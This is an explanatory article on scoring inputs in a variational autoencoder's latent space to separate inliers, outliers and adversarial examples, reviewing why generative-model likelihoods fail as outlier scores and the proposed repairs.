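# Latent-space scores for telling normal inputs, outliers and adversarial examples apart

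## What are inliers, outliers and adversarial examples, and how is a score for them judged?

A deep generative model is a neural network, or a pair of networks, that learns from examples of some kind of data and can then produce new ones. Many such models represent each input by a latent code, a vector that is often much shorter than the input. For example, ten numbers may represent the 784 pixels of a small grey image. The latent space is the set of all possible codes. A latent-space score is a number computed from an input's code, or from the model's output for that code, and used to judge whether the input resembles the training data.

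Latent-space scores matter because neural networks fail on certain inputs without any sign of failure. Some of these inputs are unfamiliar, and others come from an attacker. In *Towards Robust Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, Glazunov (2025) proposes to detect both with scores from one generative model, the variational autoencoder. His central claim is that unfamiliar inputs and attacks fall in the same empty regions, or "holes", of the latent space. Testing this claim requires exact terms for the inputs, some of the mathematics of the model, and a fair way to evaluate a detector.

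### Three kinds of input

A classifier is a network that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of categories. One trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, chooses among a thousand categories. An inlier is an input from the distribution that the model learned from, such as a new photograph of a cat. An outlier, or out-of-distribution (OOD) input, comes from a different distribution. Glazunov's example is a picture of a measuring tape, which has no category in ImageNet and which the network labels a chainsaw with a probability of at least 90%. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model fail. In Glazunov's illustration, the same network labels an altered picture of a cat a peacock, again with a probability of at least 90%.

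Whether an input is an outlier depends on the model. A handwritten digit is an inlier for a model of digits and an outlier for a model of clothes. The term is also vague. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) quote a 1969 definition of an outlier as something that deviates "markedly" from the rest of its sample, and they object that it doesn't specify how to measure deviation or how much is enough. The choice of measure matters because two images can have similar pixels but very different features when a network processes them. One option is to measure deviation in those features, as latent-space scores do. There is only a loose convention for describing the degree of deviation, by which "near" outliers resemble the training data and "far" outliers do not.

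The survey also distinguishes some related fields that share methods but test them differently. Novelty detection treats all the training data as one normal class. Open-set recognition trains on some classes of a dataset and holds back the rest as unknowns. OOD detection research usually takes its abnormal inputs from another dataset, which tends to make them easier to detect.

Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, require that a person can still recognise the attacker's altered image as what it was before. Their definition excludes images of random noise and so-called fooling images, although these also expose limits of current classifiers. Glazunov points out that an attacker who only wants the attack to succeed has no reason to keep the image recognisable.

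### Attacks on a classifier and attacks on an encoder

An attack on a classifier tries to change the label f(x) that the classifier gives to an image x. The attacker looks for the image x* closest to x for which f(x*) differs from f(x) or, in the targeted version, equals a label the attacker chose. The named attack algorithms differ mostly in how they search for x*.

An encoder attack targets the latent code. Kos and colleagues motivate it with an example in which two people exchange pictures and, to save bandwidth, send only the latent codes, which the receiver's copy of the model turns back into pictures. The attacker, who also has a copy of the model, alters a picture of a kitten so that its code matches that of another image, such as a request to pay money into his account. He puts the altered picture on a web page. The sender likes it and sends its code, and the receiver sees the other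 image, even though nobody tampered with the message in transit.

Kos and colleagues reach this result in three ways. They train a small classifier on the latent codes and attack that, they push the reconstruction directly towards a target picture, or they push the code towards the target's code. They call the first method a "classifier attack", although the model being attacked is the generative one. It tends to give the poorest reconstructions because the added classifier makes its own errors. Glazunov's version looks for the perturbation ε, no larger than a set limit δ, that moves the code distribution of x + ε as far as possible from that of x. It uses no target picture.

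The two kinds of attack test a detector built on a generative model in different ways. An encoder attack is designed to displace the latent code, whereas a classifier attack is made against another network and displaces the code only if the encoder shares that network's weakness. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, warns that the generative models several defences use to clean up suspicious inputs can themselves be attacked.

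### Why a classifier is confident about all three

Most image classifiers end in a softmax function. The network computes one raw number a_k for each category k, and softmax turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to one:

p_k = exp(a_k) / Σ_j exp(a_j)

With three categories and raw numbers 5, 1 and 0, the first category gets a confidence of 97.6%. Doubling all three numbers raises that to 99.96%. Confidence increases as the raw numbers are scaled up, whatever produced them.

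Glazunov cites a proof that softmax works much like k-means clustering, which assigns every point to the nearest of k centres. Softmax divides the network's feature space into cones, one for each category, so every point falls into some cone. This suits inliers, because training raises the probability assigned to the correct label. But outliers also fall into a cone, because no region is reserved for inputs outside those categories. An input near a border needs only a small change in the right direction to cross it, and a classifier attack makes that change.

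The cones do not explain everything, because softmax could still signal that no category fits by spreading its shares evenly, at 0.1% each over a thousand categories. Ordinary training contains no image for which that is the right answer, so it does not teach the network to give it. Glazunov adds that a modern network has far more parameters than training examples, so many parameter settings would fit the data about equally well but may disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Training keeps only one of these settings, so the network's output does not show the disagreement.

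Adding a category for outliers is an obvious remedy, but Glazunov cites an impossibility theorem by Fang and colleagues against it. If inliers and outliers can occur in the same part of the input space, and the available rules include a perfect one for each group taken separately, then no learning method that sees only inliers gets close to the best rule for every possible kind of outlier. He takes this as a reason to use generative models instead of classifiers. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the theorem covers any rule that sorts inputs into the known classes plus "outlier", including a classifier that uses a generative model's score to reject outliers. A generative model may still do better on the outliers that occur in practice, but only experiments can show that.

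### The variational autoencoder

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which models data as the result of two random steps. The model first draws a code z from a fixed distribution called the prior, p(z), then draws the input x from a distribution p(x|z) that depends on z. The prior is usually a standard normal distribution, which is centred on zero, has variance 1 in every direction, and has no parameters to learn.

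The decoder, the network for the second step, takes a code z and returns the parameters of p(x|z), for instance the probability that each pixel of a black-and-white image is white. The encoder works in the opposite direction. It takes an input x and returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension of the latent space, which define a normal distribution, the posterior q(z|x). An image thus corresponds to a small cloud of codes, which is smaller when the encoder places the image more precisely. To get a single code, one draws standard normal noise ε and computes z = μ + σε. Because this z depends smoothly on μ and σ, gradient-based training can adjust the encoder's weights.

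Ideally, training would maximise the probability density that the model gives to each training image, averaged over all codes:

p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

This is the marginal likelihood, and with a neural network as decoder the integral has no usable formula. Kingma and Welling maximise a lower bound on its logarithm instead, known as the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)), with z drawn from q(z|x)

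The first term favours good reconstruction, because it is higher when codes from an image's own cloud give that image a high probability. The second term subtracts the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the posterior and the prior, which measures how far the two distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. This pulls every posterior towards the prior. For normal distributions, the divergence is exactly ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) for each dimension, so a cloud at μ = 2 with σ = 0.5 has a divergence of about 2.3. If all the clouds were identical to the prior, the codes would carry no information about the images and reconstruction would suffer, so training balances the two terms.

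The gap between the bound and the truth has an exact form too:

log p(x) = ELBO(x) + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

Here p(z|x) is the true posterior, the distribution over codes that the decoder and prior imply for x. The encoder only approximates it. Training improves this approximation on the training images, but the approximation may be much worse on an outlier, so two inputs with the same ELBO can have quite different likelihoods.

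A better estimate of p(x) comes from importance sampling. One could draw codes from the prior and average p(x|z), but almost all of those codes decode to other images and contribute next to nothing. So one draws N codes from the encoder's posterior, where good explanations of x ought to lie, and corrects for that preference by division:

p(x) ≈ (1/N) Σ_i p(x|z_i) p(z_i) / q(z_i|x)

*Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov, 2015) shows that the average is an unbiased estimate of p(x). The expected logarithm of the average is a lower bound on log p(x). This bound never gets looser as N grows, and it equals the ELBO when N = 1.

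The order of averaging and taking logarithms matters. Suppose two codes give the terms 1 and 9. Their average is 5, whose logarithm is 1.61, whereas the average of their logarithms is 1.10. Glazunov first states the estimate correctly, but when he later takes its logarithm to split it into parts, he puts the logarithm inside the sum. The resulting formula estimates the ELBO, however many codes are used. His analysis of where the estimate varies most starts from this formula.

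### Latent codes in other generative models

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns a random vector, called the latent code, into an image, while a second network learns to tell generated images from real ones. The basic GAN has no encoder, so finding the code for a given image requires a search or an extra network. According to Salehi and colleagues, GAN-based detectors rely on the assumption that only normal inputs have a code that produces a closely matching image.

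A normalizing flow is a chain of invertible transformations between images and codes. Each code has as many dimensions as its image, and the model gives an exact density for every input.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images in many small steps. Its nearest equivalent to a latent code is the image with noise added up to a chosen step. This noisy image is the same size as the original, and at the last step it is almost pure noise. Some diffusion models, however, first compress the image with an autoencoder and work on the compressed version.

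Glazunov chose the VAE because, unlike a GAN, it yields a density estimate and, unlike a flow, it compresses the input into a much smaller code. This compression forces the model to keep the features that matter most for reconstruction.

### From a score to a decision

A scoring function assigns each input a number. Here, a higher number means the input is more abnormal, so a likelihood must be negated before it can be used as a score. A detector flags every input whose score is at or above a threshold and passes the rest.

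Nobody can collect all possible outliers in advance, so developers have to base a practical threshold on inliers. If they set it at the score that 95% of known inliers stay below, about one inlier in twenty will raise a false alarm. How much that rate matters in use depends on how rare abnormal inputs are.

One threshold is enough to separate normal scores from abnormal ones. Separating three classes with a single score takes two thresholds, and it works only if the classes fall in separate bands, for example with inliers low, outliers in the middle and attacks at the top. Glazunov claims that outliers and attacks fall into the same holes, which would give them similar scores that no threshold could separate. His algorithm therefore uses two scores. The first flags abnormal inputs, and the second, computed only for flagged inputs, sorts them into outliers and attacks.

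The success rates of the two stages multiply. If the first stage flags 80% of attacks and the second labels 90% of those correctly, the detector identifies 72% of attacks. A good result for either stage alone can therefore overstate how well the complete system works.

### AUROC, AUPRC and FPR80

Researchers usually compare scores without choosing a threshold. The most common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random abnormal input scores higher than a random inlier, with ties counted as half. A perfect score has an AUROC of 100% and chance gives 50%. A value well below 50% means the score tends to rank inliers above abnormal inputs.

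For example, four inliers might have the scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and three outliers 0.6, 0.8 and 1.5. That makes twelve pairs of one inlier and one outlier. The outliers at 0.6 and 0.8 each score higher than three inliers, and the one at 1.5 scores higher than all four. The outlier therefore has the higher score in ten of the twelve pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

The same seven inputs serve for the other two measures. Lowering the threshold step by step gives:

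| Flag scores at or above | Outliers flagged (of 3) | Inliers flagged (of 4) | Share of flags that are outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 4 | 43% |

The last column is the precision, and the share of outliers flagged is the recall. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises how precision changes as recall rises. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each point where another outlier is flagged. Here those values are 100%, 67% and 75%, which average 81%. Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on the mix of the test set. A useless score would get about 43% here, because three of the seven inputs are outliers, but 0.1% if one input in a thousand were an outlier.

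FPR80 is the share of inliers wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 80% of abnormal inputs, so lower is better. With three outliers, catching at least 80% means catching all three. This requires lowering the threshold to 0.6, which wrongly flags one inlier in four and gives an FPR80 of 25%.

Both AUPRC and FPR80 change if one treats inliers as the positive class, the one to be caught. In the example, a threshold that accepts at least 80% of inliers has to accept all four, and it then also accepts two of the three outliers, so FPR80 is 67% instead of 25%. AUROC stays at 83% either way. Glazunov's description of the three measures doesn't say which class he treats as positive, so his AUROC figures are the safest to compare with other work. On one of his harder tests, a score with an AUROC of 89.98% has an FPR80 of 16.03%. If outliers are the positive class, the detector flags about one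 inlier in six to catch four outliers in five.

### The datasets

Five collections of small images recur in this research:

- MNIST: handwritten digits from 0 to 9, grey, 28 by 28 pixels.
- Fashion-MNIST: shoes, shirts, bags and other clothing in ten classes, in the same format as MNIST.
- KMNIST: handwritten characters from classical Japanese texts, again in the format of MNIST and closer to it in appearance than clothing is.
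- SVHN: digits from photographs of house numbers, in colour, 32 by 32 pixels.
- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, also 32 by 32 pixels.

These are easy images by current standards, and a VAE compresses them heavily. In his first set of experiments, Glazunov used 10 latent dimensions for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 20 for SVHN and 70 for CIFAR-10, whose colour images each contain 3,072 numbers.

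A typical experiment trains a model on one dataset and treats the test images of another as outliers. Careful studies also swap the datasets, because a score can do very well in one direction for reasons unrelated to recognising unfamiliar inputs. Glazunov trained VAEs on MNIST and scored inputs by their estimated likelihood, averaged over many sampled versions of the decoder. The AUROC against Fashion-MNIST was 99.98%. With the datasets swapped, it was 40.43%, which is worse than chance.

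## Why is the likelihood of an input not a reliable score?

Likelihood often fails as an outlier score for images, sometimes much more badly than in Glazunov's test with clothes as inliers and digits as outliers. It seems like an obvious choice because a density must integrate to one over all possible images, so a model that gives its training images a high density should have little left for other kinds of images. The idea of rejecting low-density inputs goes back at least to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop.

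### The 2018 finding

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on one dataset and computed the likelihood of test images from that dataset and from another in the same format. They reported results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

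| Glow trained on | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |

In both cases the outliers have the higher likelihood. The gap of 1.075 bits between CIFAR-10 and SVHN applies to each of 3,072 pixel values, so the density of a typical house number is about 2 to the power of 3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Histograms showed that the whole SVHN distribution had shifted toward higher likelihoods, not just a few extreme images. SVHN also had the higher likelihood under Glow models trained on ImageNet or on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. A VAE and a PixelCNN, an autoregressive model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, failed in the same way. However, a Glow trained on SVHN does not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood.

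The authors tested some simple explanations for the gap. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows left it almost unchanged. Stopping training early would not have helped, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout. A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of the log-density of the code and a volume term, which measures how much the flow stretches the space around an image. SVHN codes had slightly lower densities than CIFAR-10 codes, as outliers should, but the volume term outweighed this difference. However, a flow whose volume term was the same for every image also gave SVHN higher likelihoods.

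*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) measured the failure as AUROC with another flow, RealNVP. The AUROC was 6.0% with CIFAR-10 as inliers and SVHN as outliers, and 10.8% with Fashion-MNIST as inliers and MNIST as outliers. With the inliers and outliers swapped, it was 98.4% and 99.99% respectively. Reversing the score would raise the 6.0% to 94.0% but lower the 99.99% to 0.01%, and a developer who doesn't know what the outliers will be cannot know which direction to choose.

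### High density but little probability

One explanation is that high density does not imply high probability. The probability of a region also depends on its volume, and in many dimensions the densest region can be so small that samples almost never fall in it. For example, a standard normal distribution in d dimensions has its highest density at the origin. But a sample's squared distance from the origin is a sum of d terms that each average 1, so nearly all samples lie at a distance close to √d, which is about 55 for 3,072 dimensions. In that case, the log-density at the origin is about 1,536 higher than at a typical sample, even though in practice no sample will land there.

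*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that house numbers occupy a similar position in a model of CIFAR-10. The evidence is that the model never generates anything like them. A model of Fashion-MNIST also never generated an all-black image, even though it gave that image the highest density of any input tested.

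They therefore propose to check whether inputs belong to the model's typical set, where −log p(x) is close to its average value, the entropy H. For a batch of M inputs, the typicality test computes

ε̂ = | (1/M) Σ_m [−log p(x_m)] − H |

and rejects the batch if ε̂ is too large. The authors estimate H by averaging −log p(x) over the training images. To set the threshold, they repeatedly draw batches from held-out inliers, compute ε̂ for each, and take a high quantile of the results. A batch can now fail because its likelihood is too high as well as because it is too low.

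For a single input, the typicality test amounts to a two-sided threshold on likelihood. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that it cannot detect outliers whose likelihoods are distributed like those of inliers. Larger batches make the average more precise, but they help only if all the inputs in a batch come from the same source, which is rarely true in practice. Nalisnick and colleagues note that the test can also miss outliers whose typical set lies inside the model's own, and that this risk grows with the model's entropy. They also found that results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between types of model.

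### Why simple images get high likelihoods

The typical set doesn't explain why house numbers in particular get a high density. In their 2018 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues trace this to variance. Suppose inliers and outliers have the same mean image. Expanding log p(x) around that mean to second order gives

E_out[log p(x)] − E_in[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr( C (Σ_out − Σ_in) )

where C is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at the mean, and Σ_out and Σ_in are the covariances of the two datasets. For a flow with a constant volume term and a normal prior, the curvature is negative. If the outliers also vary less than the inliers, the product is positive and the outliers get the higher likelihood. Summed over all pixels, the variances of the red, green and blue channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The predicted sign is therefore the same whatever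 parameters the flow has learned.

The authors call this approximation crude, and the calculation covers only constant-volume flows. But it implies that moving every pixel towards grey, which shrinks the variance, should raise the likelihood. They tested this on both datasets, and the likelihood rose in each.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute the problem to complexity more generally. In one experiment that Salehi and colleagues describe, they gradually simplified random noise by averaging neighbouring pixels in steps, to show that simpler inputs can get higher likelihoods. Constant images, the extreme case, had the highest likelihood of all under the 2018 flows, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model. Complexity also strongly affects the likelihood bounds of diffusion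 models, according to *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023).

The repair that Serrà and colleagues propose is to subtract an estimate of complexity:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D − L(x)

Here D is the number of pixel values and L(x) is the image's compressed size in bits per dimension under a general-purpose format such as PNG. Suppose a photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 5.5 under PNG, while an image of a house number takes 2.4 and 3.5. Likelihood alone makes the photograph look more abnormal, but the corrected scores, −2.0 for the photograph and −1.1 for the house number, correctly rank the house number as more abnormal.

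This score is effectively a likelihood ratio. A compressor that uses few bits for some images acts like a distribution that gives those images high probability, so S compares the trained model with a generic model of images. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) interprets several repairs the same way, as tests of the inlier distribution against a stand-in for the unknown outlier distribution.

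*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) uses a second trained model as the stand-in. This background model learns from perturbed copies of the training images and is meant to capture their general statistics but not their content. With p_b(x) as its likelihood, the score is

log p_b(x) − log p(x)

A model of Fashion-MNIST clothing images motivated the correction. The likelihood it gave an image rose closely with the share of black pixels, so MNIST digits, which have large black backgrounds, tended to get high likelihoods. The correction raised the AUROC for telling the two datasets apart from 9.1% to 99.6%.

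Such a gain is not guaranteed. *Resultant* (2024) compares the average gap between inliers and outliers before and after the correction. Subtracting the background term widens this gap only if the background model gives outliers a higher average log-likelihood than inliers. The correction therefore helps when the outliers are digits on black backgrounds, but it would narrow the gap when the outliers are busier than the training images.

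### How flows predict pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko and colleagues looked inside the flows for the mechanism. Glow and RealNVP consist largely of coupling layers, each of which divides the pixels into two groups, a and b. It leaves x_a unchanged and uses a neural network to compute a shift t and a scale s from it, then transforms the other group:

y_b = (x_b + t(x_a)) · exp(s(x_a))

The volume term for this layer is the sum of the values of s, so large scales raise the likelihood. But large outputs y_b lower it, because the prior peaks at zero. A layer can have both large scales and small outputs only if −t(x_a) is close to x_b, that is, if the network predicts the pixels in group b from those in group a.

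In the usual design, the two groups of pixels, a and b, alternate like the squares of a checkerboard. Every pixel in b then has neighbours in a, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. A flow trained only on clothes could therefore predict the pixels of a handwritten digit very well. Prediction is easiest in large patches of a single colour, which would explain why simple images and plain backgrounds get such high likelihoods.

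The authors then tried to disable the mechanism. Dividing the image into top and bottom halves removes most of the neighbours, but an early layer encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer used it. Adding a narrow bottleneck to the network worked better. With clothes as inliers, the flow now gave them higher likelihoods than digits. With CelebA as inliers, the ranking improved, though SVHN still received slightly higher likelihoods. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between complexity and likelihood, because the authors changed the suspected cause and saw the effect change.

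They also trained RealNVP on features from EfficientNet instead of on pixels. EfficientNet is a classifier trained on ImageNet, and it turns each image into 1,792 numbers. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 6.0% to 73.3%, and for CelebA against SVHN from 6.3% to 99.99%. The features have more than half as many dimensions as the pixels, so high dimension alone can't explain the failure on pixels. But some of the improvement must come from what EfficientNet had learned from labelled photographs, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the choice of representation.

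When the authors trained a flow to give CIFAR-10 high likelihoods and CelebA low ones, it did so, which suggests that a lack of capacity is not the problem either. But the same flow gave SVHN likelihoods similar to those of CIFAR-10, so training against known outliers did not carry over to others.

### The white noise test

If a model can predict an outlier's pixels fairly well, its prediction errors may still contain a pattern. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, build a test on this idea. They treat an image as a sequence of d values, predict each value from the earlier ones, and divide the error by its standard deviation. For inliers, a good predictor leaves errors that resemble white noise, with no correlation between one position and another. For outliers, some correlation should remain. The score is the Box–Pierce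 statistic, a standard tool for time series:

Q = d Σ_l ρ̂_l²

Here ρ̂_l is the correlation between errors l positions apart, and the sum runs over L distances. If the errors are independent noise, each distance adds about 1 to Q. With 3,072 values, a real correlation of 0.1 at one distance adds about 31. The authors use only distances that correspond to vertical steps in the image, because the others mostly add noise.

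For VAEs, the reconstruction is first subtracted from the image, and a linear predictor is then fitted to the residual. The table gives the AUROC in percent for a VAE with 64 latent dimensions. TinyImageNet consists of downsized ImageNet pictures. The two-sided score flags inputs whose likelihood is far above or below the inlier median.

| Inliers | Outliers | Likelihood | Two-sided likelihood | Ratio to compressor | White noise |
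|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 64 | 47 | 39 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 9 | 81 | 90 | 67 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 88 | 85 | 98 | 93 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 26 | 69 | 99 | 99 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 28 | 51 | 64 | 92 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 4 | 87 | 91 | 99 |

Every repair beats plain likelihood when the outliers come from SVHN. When CIFAR-10 images are the inliers and CelebA faces are the outliers, the two-sided score and the compressor ratio do worse than chance, and the white noise test only matches plain likelihood. The white noise test has the best average rank, but with an autoregressive model in place of the VAE, it reaches only 62% for TinyImageNet against SVHN, while the two-sided score reaches 93%.

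Wang and colleagues also tried a model with no neural network, a single multivariate normal distribution fitted to the pixels. Its likelihood gave an AUROC of 2% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Coupling layers therefore cannot be the root cause of the failure, although they may be how it arises in flows. A normal distribution models only the mean of each pixel and the correlations between pixels, so the result fits the accounts based on variance and local correlation. It also fits the typical-set account, since the distribution is high-dimensional.

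The white noise test on this simple model gave 95%. Linear correlations are therefore enough to separate many standard pairs of datasets, so a high AUROC on these pairs is weak evidence that a score captures what an image depicts. This also applies to scores computed from latent codes.

### Would a perfect density model solve the problem?

Most of these explanations concern models that only approximate the true density. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even knowing the true density exactly would not be enough to detect anomalies reliably, because a density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data.

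Suppose an invertible function f replaces each x by z = f(x). In one dimension, a short interval dx becomes an interval of length |f′(x)| dx. The probability inside it stays the same, so stretching the interval must lower the density:

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

In several dimensions, the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant, which measures the change in volume, replaces |f′(x)|. Let f be the cumulative distribution function F of x, which gives the probability of a value no greater than x. Its derivative is the density p_X(x), so the formula becomes p_X(x) / p_X(x), which is 1 everywhere.

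For example, let x lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The density is 0.2 at x = 0.1 and 1.8 at x = 0.9, so 0.1 looks more abnormal. The cumulative distribution function F(x) = x² maps these values to 0.01 and 0.81, which both have density 1 in the new coordinate. No information is lost, since taking the square root recovers x, but density no longer distinguishes the two points. The typicality test also fails, because every point has the average log-density. For images, the same construction works one coordinate at a time, using the distribution of each coordinate given the earlier ones.

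A change of coordinates can also give the density almost any values. Suppose s(x) is a continuous target score that stays above some positive minimum. Replacing the last coordinate with the integral of p_X/s along that coordinate changes volume by a factor of p_X/s, so the new density, p_X divided by this factor, is exactly s. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that a change of coordinates can swap the densities of an inlier and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution, such as a standard normal, unchanged. Knowing that latent codes follow a standard normal distribution overall is therefore not enough to conclude that a code in a dense region belongs to a normal input.

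Their pixel example shows that likelihood can mislead even without unusual coordinates. Almost all the pixels in an image are near-black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A viewer would find the white pixels odd. But the near-black colours fill a volume a thousand times larger than the whites, so both groups have a density of about 0.001. Judged by density, only the dark grey, at 0.0001, is abnormal.

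Le Lan and Dinh conclude that a detector needs an explicit assumption about outliers, and favour ratios of two densities. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. This supports the compressor and background ratios, but it doesn't show that either has the right denominator.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, blame the models instead. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, however many samples they took. If CIFAR-10 and SVHN images never overlap, the true density of a house number under the CIFAR-10 distribution is zero in any coordinates, and a perfect model would detect every one. On this view, a high likelihood for SVHN is an estimation error. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*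 (2019) gives a one-dimensional example of such an error, in which the best-fitting normal distribution peaks at a value that is highly atypical of the data. This would happen with two tight clusters at −1 and 1, where the fitted peak is at 0.

The disagreement is about whether inliers and outliers overlap. Le Lan and Dinh reply that the datasets may not be completely separate, since even slight Gaussian noise on the images makes every density positive. Zhang and colleagues explain more naturally why CIFAR-10 contains no house numbers. But in practice, deep density models spread some density over the whole input space, so a detector has to compare positive densities, and that comparison depends on coordinates. The typical-set account also still holds in a limited form, because a model can wrongly give house numbers a high density and still almost never generate one if they occupy a small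 enough volume.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on every score. Many images share each score, so one can construct an outlier distribution from only some of the inlier images at each score and still get the same distribution of scores. The AUROC is then 50%, even if the score uses the true inlier density. No detector can beat chance on every possible outlier distribution, so anyone claiming success has to specify which outliers they mean.

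### Likelihood regret

The repairs so far treat the model mostly as a source of densities. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, observed that many of them fail on VAEs, and proposed a score that uses the VAE's encoder. For each input, they keep the decoder fixed and search for the posterior that gives the highest ELBO. Likelihood regret is the improvement over the posterior that the encoder supplied:

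LR(x) = max_q ELBO(x; q) − ELBO(x; q_encoder)

The ELBO is log p(x) minus the encoder's approximation error. With the decoder fixed, log p(x) does not depend on the approximate posterior q, so it cancels when the encoder's ELBO is subtracted from the ELBO found by a separate search for a better q. A simple image therefore gains no direct advantage from its high likelihood. The difference is the part of the error that the search removes, which should be small for inliers and larger for outliers.

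Xiao and colleagues report that likelihood regret gave the best overall detection among the methods they compared in their experiments on VAEs. But the formula shows that the regret could also be small for some outliers. The encoder may already give a simple outlier a good code, which leaves little to improve, or there may be no code that reconstructs the outlier, so optimisation cannot find a much better one. The score also requires a new optimisation for every input, while plain likelihood only requires evaluating the trained networks.

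### What research since 2025 has concluded

Recent work has not made plain likelihood a reliable detector. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) mainly criticise detectors built on classifiers, but they conclude that generative models also have fundamental limitations and are poorly suited to principled detection. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) still treats the likelihood paradox as a problem to reduce.

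*OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained flows detect outliers as well as fully trained ones, and mostly better, especially when the outliers differ in content from the training data. The paper uses a score computed layer by layer, so its result is consistent with the 2018 finding that early stopping doesn't remove the likelihood gap. The result suggests that further training for likelihood can make a model a worse detector.

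*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes the usual fixes for reducing the model to one or a few numbers derived from its final likelihood. It instead keeps the likelihoods at every node of a probabilistic circuit, a model that builds up a distribution from many simpler ones. However, like the typicality test on larger batches, this method tests groups of inputs, so it does not show whether a single image is an outlier.

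## What does an input's position in latent space reveal?

A likelihood depends on where an input's code lies and on how well the model reproduces the input from that code. Position scores are computed from the code alone, on the assumption that inliers fill a known region of latent space and other inputs lie outside it.

### Distance from the centre of the prior

The simplest position score is the norm ‖z‖, the distance of a code from the centre of the prior. The typical-set argument applies here too: codes drawn from a standard normal prior with m dimensions lie mostly in a shell of radius about √m. The spread around that radius is about 0.7 whatever m is, so the shell gets relatively thinner as m grows. For the smallest and largest latent spaces in Glazunov's first experiments, the numbers are:

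| Latent dimensions m | √m | Range containing 95% of norms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.80 to 4.53 |
| 70 | 8.37 | 6.98 to 9.75 |

A code at distance 5.5 from the centre is too far out in 10 dimensions but too close in 70. Scoring by distance from the centre would rank it as very normal in 70 dimensions, although the prior almost never produces such a code there. The better score is the distance from the shell of radius √m, | ‖z‖ − √m |, which is the latent-space version of the typicality test.

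In a VAE, the radius is uncertain. Most people would compute the norm from the mean μ of an image's cloud of codes and ignore its standard deviation σ. If the clouds together match the prior and every σ is 0.5, the means have a variance of only 0.75 per dimension, and their shell has a radius of about 2.7 for m = 10 and 7.2 for m = 70. Dimensions that the encoder ignores shrink the radius further, because their means are close to zero, so a developer would have to measure it on inliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (Osada, Takahashi and colleagues, 2023) avoids VAEs partly because their latent codes are only approximately normal, so the norm does not measure typicality correctly.

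### What the norm leaves out

Codes in very different places can have the same norm. Osada and colleagues give the example of [√5, 0, 0, 0, 0], which lies exactly on the shell in five dimensions even though its first coordinate is unusually large. The example is fairly weak, because a standard normal variable is at least √5 from zero about 2.5% of the time, and the prior has the same density everywhere on the shell, including at [1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. Direction helps detect abnormal inputs only if their codes lie in some directions more often than others.

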